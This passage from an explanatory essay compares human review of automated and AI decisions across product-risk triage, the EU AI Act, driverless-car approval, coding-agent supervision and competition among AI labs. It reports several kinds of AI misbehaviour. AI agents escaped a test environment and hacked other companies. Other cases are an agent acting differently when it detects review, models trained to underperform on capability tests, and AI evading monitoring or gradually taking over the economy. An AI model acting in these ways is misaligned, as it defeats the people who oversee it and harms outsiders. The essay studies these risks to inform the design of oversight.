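where m₀ is the miss rate when people review everything and m₁ the miss rate when they review only the risky plans. If people reviewing everything had missed only 30%, the break-even point would be 12.5%. Triage is therefore easiest to justify where full review had already become nominal. A company whose reviewers were doing well needs very accurate ratings.

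The benefit also depends on giving reviewers the time that triage saves. The table keeps u at 10%, against a starting point of 80% let through when people review everything:

| What the company does with the saved time | Reviewers' miss rate | Harmful plans let through |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it all to risky plans | 20% | 28% |
| Gives part of it to risky plans | 50% | 55% |
| Cuts staff until reviewers are as overloaded as before | 80% | 82% |

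In the last row, triage saves money but makes review slightly worse. Meta's job cuts don't show that this happened there, because its AI may have removed enough paperwork to give the remaining reviewers more time for each plan.

The formula overstates the share of harmful plans let through if the automated path stops some of them. For example, if the path's requirements stop 40% of the harmful plans wrongly rated low-risk, the share in the first row falls from 28% to 24%.

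A company can easily overestimate how well its ratings work if it measures only the share of low ratings that are correct. Suppose 40 of Meta's 1,800 monthly plans are harmful and the system rates 1,620 as low-risk. If u is 10%, four of the plans rated low-risk are harmful, so 99.8% of the low ratings are correct. If u is 75%, 30 are harmful, and 98.1% of the low ratings are still correct. Both figures would look good in a compliance report, but in the second case triage does no better than the overloaded reviewers did. To estimate u, the company has to divide the number of harmful plans rated low-risk by the total number of harmful plans.

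### The EU's risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most alone. Because legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses, a developer can't avoid the duties just by declaring its hiring software safe.

But the Act also lets developers do some of the rating. Under Article 6, a provider may conclude that a system on the list of sensitive uses isn't high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people. As with Meta's questionnaire, the company that gains from the lower rating makes the first judgment. Meta's own review software probably isn't high-risk under the Act, since assessing product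 features isn't a listed use.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

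These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Critics of Article 14 often say it assumes that overseers with the right tools and training can do the job. The evidence from other fields is discouraging. Patriot crews had the authority to stop a shot, and Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, but both let through errors they were there to catch. Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to be enough either, since developers who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions more freely than those who didn't. The article is right to put the duty on designers, who can change what overseers see and how many cases reach them. But it doesn't set a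 minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Testing them with planted errors would show whether a design that meets the requirements on paper works in practice.

### Checking the low-risk pile

Random checks are the most direct way to find out whether low ratings are right. If Meta had experts fully review 50 low-rated plans a month, the human workload in the example would rise by a little over a quarter. After six months, the sample of 300 would contain about six harmful plans at the higher error rate, and usually one or none at the lower rate. The experts should examine the feature itself, because a questionnaire that misled the software could mislead them too. Checking before launch would also let them stop the harmful plans they find.

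Someone outside the product team could assign the ratings instead. At five minutes each, 1,800 plans a month would take 150 hours, roughly one full-time job. Meta could easily afford this, but one person reading 1,800 mostly harmless forms would soon start skimming. It would be better to send some kinds of plan to a human reviewer automatically, such as anything aimed at minors or involving biometric data. It is harder for a team to deny that a feature is aimed at minors than to persuade itself that the feature is low-risk. Such rules also send reviewers some harmless plans, so adding too many will bring back the queue.

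Triage also needs a rule for many small plans that add up to a large one. Suppose an app keeps location data for 30 days, and any extension of 30 days or more requires human review. A team that adds ten days at a time can reach 120 days in nine steps without triggering a review. This could happen without anyone intending it, if nine managers each requested one extension.

The company can prevent it by comparing each proposal with the last version a person approved, not the current version. The third ten-day extension would then go to a reviewer. This works for anything software can add up, such as storage time, the number of users affected or the amount of money an agent may spend. The combined effect of other changes is harder to measure. One team might let strangers message teenagers while another starts suggesting new contacts to them, and each plan could look harmless on its own. To catch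 such combinations, a reviewer has to examine the whole product from time to time, even if every recent change was rated low-risk.

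## Relaxing review after a good record: driverless taxis and experienced agent users

Triage relies on a judgment about each plan. A company can instead judge the planner by its record, and check it less once it has gone long enough without a serious mistake. Most employers treat new staff this way, with good reason. Review costs about the same every time, while each harmless plan lowers the best estimate of p, the chance that the next one is harmful. Eventually p·d·L falls below the cost of checking, and the reviewer's time would do more good elsewhere.

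It is hard to know how long a good record must be to justify relaxing review. By the formula given earlier for audit samples, the chance of n harmless plans in a row falls to 5% when the rate of harmful plans is about 3/n. So after n harmless plans, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 plans.

In the earlier purchasing example, a wrong order cost $50,000, the buyer caught 60% of wrong orders, and each review cost $210. Review costs more than it saves when fewer than 0.7% of orders are wrong. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 430 good orders in a row to show that the error rate is that low. The record a company needs grows in proportion to the possible loss, so if a wrong order could cost $50 million, it would take about 430,000 good orders in a row.

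### California's stages for driverless cars

The reviewer in a self-driving car is a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake. Paying one for every car defeats much of the purpose of a driverless taxi. California nevertheless required an approved driver in every test car until April 2018, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

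California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current stages of approval. A company first tests its cars with safety drivers for at least 50,000 miles. It can then apply to test them with nobody in the driver's seat, and after another 50,000 miles it can apply to deploy them commercially. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

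A good safety driver prevents crashes, so a crash-free record with one in the car could hide a bad system. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* addresses this by requiring companies to report every time a test driver took over because the system had failed, even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened. An application for driverless testing must also list crashes and hard braking.

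Even so, 50,000 miles is too short a record to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. If a car drove that far without injuring anyone, the 3/n rule would show only that it has fewer than 60 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about four. The mileage requirement can still screen out cars that are plainly unready.

The DMV relies mostly on another requirement, the "safety case", which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It covers, for example, how the company tests its software, what its remote staff do and how it investigates incidents. The company writes the safety case, so its value depends on how well the DMV can find the weak points.

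### Waymo's 271 million miles

Human drivers in the United States recently had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. The calculation comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2016, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had covered 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving such cars before release could not prove them safe.

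Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, more than 200 times the distance Google had driven. It was adding millions of miles a week, so it has presumably passed Kalra and Paddock's figure since. They were still right about testing before release, because Waymo drove nearly all of these miles after removing the safety driver.

The mileage doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. The 240 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but crash statistics usually count every vehicle involved. Counting that death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed to about 380 million miles. With two deaths, the distance is about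 500 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately.

The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark for taxis on city streets. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is harder than showing that it is as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer.

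The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo's published comparisons imply these totals:

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that federal regulators require regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways, and are weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police, but does not adjust the other two rows. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied the method to the first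 56.7 million miles.

Waymo employees did this analysis, but they publish the data so that others can repeat it. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include people who were drunk or driving old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addresses the last point by comparing Waymo with recent car models driven by people. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims. Only a very large bias could explain gaps of this size.

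Judged by injuries, Waymo's record justifies removing the safety driver from its cars in these cities, but it doesn't show that the cars need no human help. They can request information from remote staff in confusing situations, which Waymo says is part of the reason it could expand safely. If Waymo cut that staff sharply, its past record would be a poor guide to its future safety.

### Cruise: a record reversed

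In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, to charge fares at all hours throughout San Francisco. Cruise lost that permission within weeks of a single crash. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

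On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were unsafe. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video the company first showed officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The company could still test with safety drivers, but it never returned to driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

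Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, but that total doesn't show how few times a car had faced any particular kind of emergency. If a fleet had faced three emergencies like this one and handled them all well, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next would still be 63%. Long experience of ordinary streets would barely lower that bound.

The case also shows that a regulator who relaxes review because of a company's good record depends on that company to report anything that would spoil the record. California's 2026 rules give the DMV more ways to respond. It can cut the size of a fleet, limit its area or hours, or require a person back in the car under certain conditions. If the danger is imminent, it can act at once. The restriction stays until the company shows it has fixed the problem. These smaller steps are useful because officials may hesitate to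 shut down a whole business over one incident.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Programmers can stop reviewing a coding agent's work without a regulator's permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' supervision of Claude Code changed with experience, at a time when it still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

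Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being in the loop) to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong (being on the loop).

That is probably right about how people work, but it doesn't show that users catch dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruptions could also rise without anyone paying closer attention, because users who no longer see approval prompts have to interrupt to stop actions they would previously have refused. A command that deletes a folder will usually finish before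 anyone can react.

Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The work evidently still got done with less supervision. But an agent can complete a task and also delete something it shouldn't have, which a success rate may not reflect.

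Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so people supervised less where mistakes are harder to spot. A model made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks its customers ran later.

Some people who check less have good reasons. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, published in October 2026, 32% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. But people in the 18 interviews behind the survey also described fatigue and deadlines. One programmer had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read any of it. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning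 because they were tired, short of time or overloaded.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as proof that a user wants the same decision made automatically in future. Repeated approval is also weak evidence that the actions were safe. Suppose a developer has approved 300 commands in a row. If they would have refused every dangerous one, the 3/n rule puts the rate of dangerous commands below 1%. But if they catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the rate could be as high as about 7%.

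### When the record doesn't apply

The 3/n rule assumes that future trials will be like past ones. Kalra and Paddock's calculation therefore holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an online discussion in December 2025.

A system's use often changes before review is relaxed, so its record may not apply to the new use. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 was little evidence of how it would treat friendly aircraft. Similarly, an agent that has issued 1,000 correct refunds hasn't shown that it can negotiate a contract. California requires a company with a driverless testing permit to apply again if it wants to add a new area, a new type of road, a different vehicle model or a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. The company must also have driven at least 25,000 miles with safety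 drivers in the conditions it is applying for.

Routine software updates aren't on that list, although an update can change how a car drives everywhere. Waymo's safety figures combine all its software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. Over 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, would have three or four, so a new version that had become as bad as a human driver would soon stand out. Deaths would take much longer to reveal a problem, because even a version ten times as deadly as human drivers would have a 53% chance of driving 5 million miles without killing anyone. Waymo says it tests each new version against set criteria before release, and those tests have to provide most of the evidence about the rarest and worst crashes.

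A good record may also be partly due to the reviewer. If a buyer corrects four of an agent's 430 orders before they go out, the factory receives only good orders and the manager sees a perfect record. But the agent failed about 1% of the time, which is above the 0.7% below which review costs more than it saves. A company therefore has to count corrections as failures, as California does with takeovers.

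The worst case is a system that behaves differently when someone is checking. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized the conditions of an official emissions test and turned on full pollution controls only then. The cars passed, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. An AI agent may be able to detect that a person is reviewing its plans because each action waits for approval. If that affects what it proposes, even 10,000 good plans under review are weak evidence of what it will do once review ends.

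### Relaxing review without giving it up

Together, these objections could justify reviewing everything forever, since every system changes and no record rules out a rare disaster. But continued review also harms people if the human alternative is worse. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they would have saved an estimated 1.1 million American lives.

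The scenario assumes that the cars will keep improving and that regulators know they are 10% safer at the start. Showing that 10% difference would take about 22 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Still, a rule that ignored experience would have kept safety drivers in Waymo's cars however few people the cars injured, and the service would probably be much smaller. Kalra and Paddock proposed adaptive regulation, in which officials plan from the start to run pilot studies, review the results on a schedule and adjust the requirements.

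A company can start by relaxing review of AI-generated plans where mistakes are cheap. If the manufacturer in the example limits an order so that the most it can lose is $5,000, review costs more than it saves once fewer than 7% of orders are bad, and about 43 good orders are enough to show that. Larger orders would still go to the buyer until the agent had a long enough record on orders of that size. Where one mistake could cost $50 million, the company would need a record of 430,000 good orders, which would take the buyer about 30 years to check at seven an hour. The company can't realistically build up that record, so it has to keep reviewing those orders or find a way to cap the loss.

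A new model should start again with an empty record. When the stakes are moderate, rebuilding the record doesn't take long, since 430 orders take the buyer about eight working days. If the supplier releases a new model every two months, the company would review everything for less than a fifth of the time. The company could shorten this period by running the new model on old orders whose right answers are already known.

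Users don't seem to go back to checking closely on their own when a new model comes out. The longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases. If users had gone back to close checking, those turns would probably have become shorter after each release. This evidence is indirect and covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, but it suggests that an employer or the agent's maker would have to build in a return to closer review.

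Some random checks should continue after routine review ends. If the buyer still examined 5% of orders, they would check about 60 a month. If a change in the agent then raised the share of bad orders to 2%, the buyer would have about an even chance of catching one within a month, by which time more than 20 bad orders would have gone through. The factory would probably notice an error as obvious as a wrong part before the buyer did. Random checks are more useful for errors that nobody downstream would report, such as consistently paying a little too much.

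They also help with a system that behaves differently under review, provided that the system can't tell in advance which plans will be checked. Making a plan wait for approval reveals that it is being checked, so it is better to choose the sample after the plans are carried out or, if an action would be hard to undo, to delay every plan, checked or not, by the same short time.

The company also needs to decide beforehand what would make it resume full review, and to keep people who can do the reviewing. Cruise could return to safety drivers because it still had some. A manufacturer that dismissed its buyer after 430 good orders might learn from a random check that the agent had got worse, and have nobody left who knew the parts well enough to take over.

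## AI companies competing with each other

Even a company that values review has less reason to wait for it if its rivals won't wait. Stockbrokers had this problem before the Market Access Rule, and the companies building the most capable AI models have it now. They need to review plans for building their next models. AI does a growing share of that work, and a company can lose its lead if it is delayed by a few weeks.

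### Why review might not survive competition

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued against a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving information, with people approving and carrying out every action. Branwen argued that people are slow, so a business that waits for them will lose to one that lets its AI act. Branwen also argued that an AI that acts will become more intelligent, because it can choose what to try and learn from the results. Drexler's open agency faces the same objection wherever people choose among the plans.

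Stock trading supports the point about speed, since nobody approves individual orders any more. But competition can eliminate human approval without eliminating every check. Automated limits survived in stock trading because the law imposed them on every broker.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how this could happen to a whole economy. In his scenario, companies hand more and more management to AI because automated companies make deals faster. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. No company or AI system intends this, and reforming one company wouldn't stop the others. The scenario's weak point is that shareholders also want to survive, so it ends badly only if they can't see the harm coming or can't act together against it.

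Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, compared this competition to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, companies copy the ones that do well, and systems that need less supervision often do better. Autonomy can therefore spread even if nobody prefers it. But people decide what counts as doing well, and a law or a demanding customer can change those standards.

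*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race between teams building AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing.

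Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It prefers that gamble to losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only

s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ/e is higher than that. With a lead of 0.2 and teams that mind a rival's win as much as a disaster (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. If they mind it less (e = 0.4), the chance falls to 50%. With the lead doubled to 0.4 as well, the leader can be completely safe.

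In the model, disaster also becomes more likely when there are more teams or when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. The model assumes that a team can always gain speed by giving up safety, which is not true of a company whose unsafe AI system breaks down in testing.

### Two companies deciding whether to keep review

Suppose companies A and B are about to release models into a market worth $20 billion in profits. If they finish together, they split it equally. Review costs each company $1 billion and takes several weeks, so a company that drops it alone finishes first and takes $14 billion, leaving $6 billion for its rival. But each company that drops review creates a 5% chance of an accident that would cost A and B $50 billion each, in lost sales and emergency regulation. That is an expected loss of $2.5 billion for each of them. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars,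 are:

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | A 9, B 9 | A 2.5, B 11.5 |
| A drops review | A 11.5, B 2.5 | A 5, B 5 |

Companies A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each makes $9 billion if both keep review and $5 billion if both drop it, but whatever the other does, each makes $2.5 billion more by dropping review than by keeping it.

In general, a company gains by dropping review if

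G + c > H

where G is the profit from getting ahead, c the cost of review, and H the company's own expected loss from the accidents it might cause. Here G is $4 billion, c is $1 billion and H is $2.5 billion. Changing the numbers can make review worth keeping:

| Change | A company's gain from dropping review |
|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion |
| A company that causes an accident must also pay $60 billion in damages | −$0.5 billion |
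| Customers distrust unreviewed models, so getting ahead is worth only $1 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| One company is so far ahead that skipping review can't change the order | −$1.5 billion |
| Both companies must wait long enough to complete a review | −$1.5 billion |

Liability protects review only if the company could pay for the damage, and a lead over a rival protects it only while the rival can't catch up by cutting corners. A compulsory wait, like a stock market's circuit breaker, removes the advantage of hurrying, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the damage from an accident.

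Companies also release models repeatedly, so if B cheats, A can drop review in the next round. B would then gain $2.5 billion once and lose $4 billion in every later round. This could deter both companies from cheating if each can see what the other is doing. This deterrent fails if one round decides the whole race, as some people expect once AI can build its own successors.

### What the companies did in 2026

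Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

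The two statements don't strictly conflict, since AI can help a great deal while people remain involved. But the 88% figure doesn't measure whether anyone reviewed the code, because a person who describes a task to an agent has steered the change even if nobody reads the result. It also doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the research plan behind the change.

OpenAI has not yet settled what place people will have in AI research. Its goals include building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop", according to its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September.

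In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic argued in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

In the two-company example, this reasoning is right about profits, because once its rival has dropped review, A makes $5 billion by dropping it too, instead of $2.5 billion. That doesn't necessarily make the decision safer, since a second careless company adds a second source of accidents. The argument holds only if having a careful company at the front prevents more harm than it adds, for example through its research or its influence on others.

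*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one AI company's safety practices can influence its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that when recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. In at least one case, a competitor quickly followed Anthropic's example. In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that day that OpenAI would do the same (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

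OpenAI also slowed down without an agreement. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was moving resources from frontier training to safety. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

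That cost may have been lower than usual. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage can use some of the computers it takes off training to serve customers.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company's research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay postpones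 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

These episodes show that companies sometimes delay voluntarily despite competition. But OpenAI's July pause followed a public failure, when another accident would have been especially damaging, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do after a year without one.

Competition has also limited what outsiders can learn from a review. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and METR could disclose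 that the redactions existed, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

### Proposals to make everyone wait

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 30 November, Amodei published a more detailed proposal, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published another.

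| Proposal | What reviewers would check | Who would check it | What would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Nothing yet | Nobody named | Nothing yet |
| Amodei's proposed law | New frontier models and companies' safety practices | The company, government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | A government power to block training, internal use or release |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Whether safeguards are good enough to pass each capability limit | Nobody named | Nothing named |

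Amodei's plan comes closest to a working system of review. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Outsiders would then test the model, and evaluators inside the company would check that its safeguards worked as described.

The plan also includes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, but it is bound only by that promise.

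The value of the wait depends on evaluators using the time to test the model, and on the agency being willing to extend it if they find a problem. The restriction covers only capability research, so a company could still sell the model or use it for safety work during the wait. The wait therefore costs the company much less than delaying a release would. It starts when each company's own model is ready, so it needn't change who is ahead.

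Lifland reports that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks for AI research and about four weeks for white-collar work. These estimates come from an uncertain model, on the assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

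That last assumption matters because a company could release many small improvements and claim that none was significant. As with changes to a product's data storage, the agency would need to compare each new model with the last one that went through the waiting period, not with its immediate predecessor.

Companies could also relabel their research to avoid limits on the computing power they use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss this problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies exempt work that speeds up progress. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would also hold back safety research.

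Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, each company would still have the same reason to drop review as in the two-company example.

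### Measuring how capable a model is

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss because companies measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to set common limits.

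Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but found three drawbacks. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out his objections:

- Loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
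- A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
- A limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 shows that loss is not the only limit. It also partly supports Branwen's claim that systems become more capable by learning through action, although those models still began by learning to predict text.

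Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger but harder to measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that loss has remained useful while many capability tests have become obsolete. A company could get a low capability score by training a model to do badly on the test. A combination of measures is therefore more promising than any single number, and outsiders would have to run the tests.

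Publishing these figures could lead companies to take more risks, because teams in the race model do so when they know how capable their rivals are. But companies can't hold each other to a limit without some such information. Giving the figures to a regulator that didn't pass them on to rivals would reduce this problem.

### Objections to slowing down together

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Others had made the same complaint about his September essay. Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) described slowing the frontier as a "moat", and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

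In the two-company example, a compulsory wait raises each company's profit from $5 billion to $9 billion and also makes accidents less likely, so a company might support it for either reason. Whether the rules burden smaller rivals more than the leaders is therefore a better test than whether they serve the companies' interests. A wait for only the most capable models mostly burdens the leaders. Compulsory testing and resident evaluators would be harder on a new company trying to catch up, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company earns.

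Karpf's objection about enforcement is stronger. Amodei compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by giving the government power to block a model, but Congress would have to pass it. Until then, Anthropic hosts its evaluators voluntarily.

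Agreements among the companies may be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

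The subscribers have a real interest at stake, because rivals that agree to delay better products can harm customers even when the motive is safety. A waiting period set by law would avoid much of this problem, because each company would be obeying a public rule and officials rather than competitors would decide how long the delay lasts.

An American law would not bind foreign companies. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination with their governments as a separate step. Lifland's median estimate suggests that the proposed wait alone wouldn't erase American companies' lead in automating AI research if they are more than two months ahead. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead over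 China. He favors pausing research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international deal.

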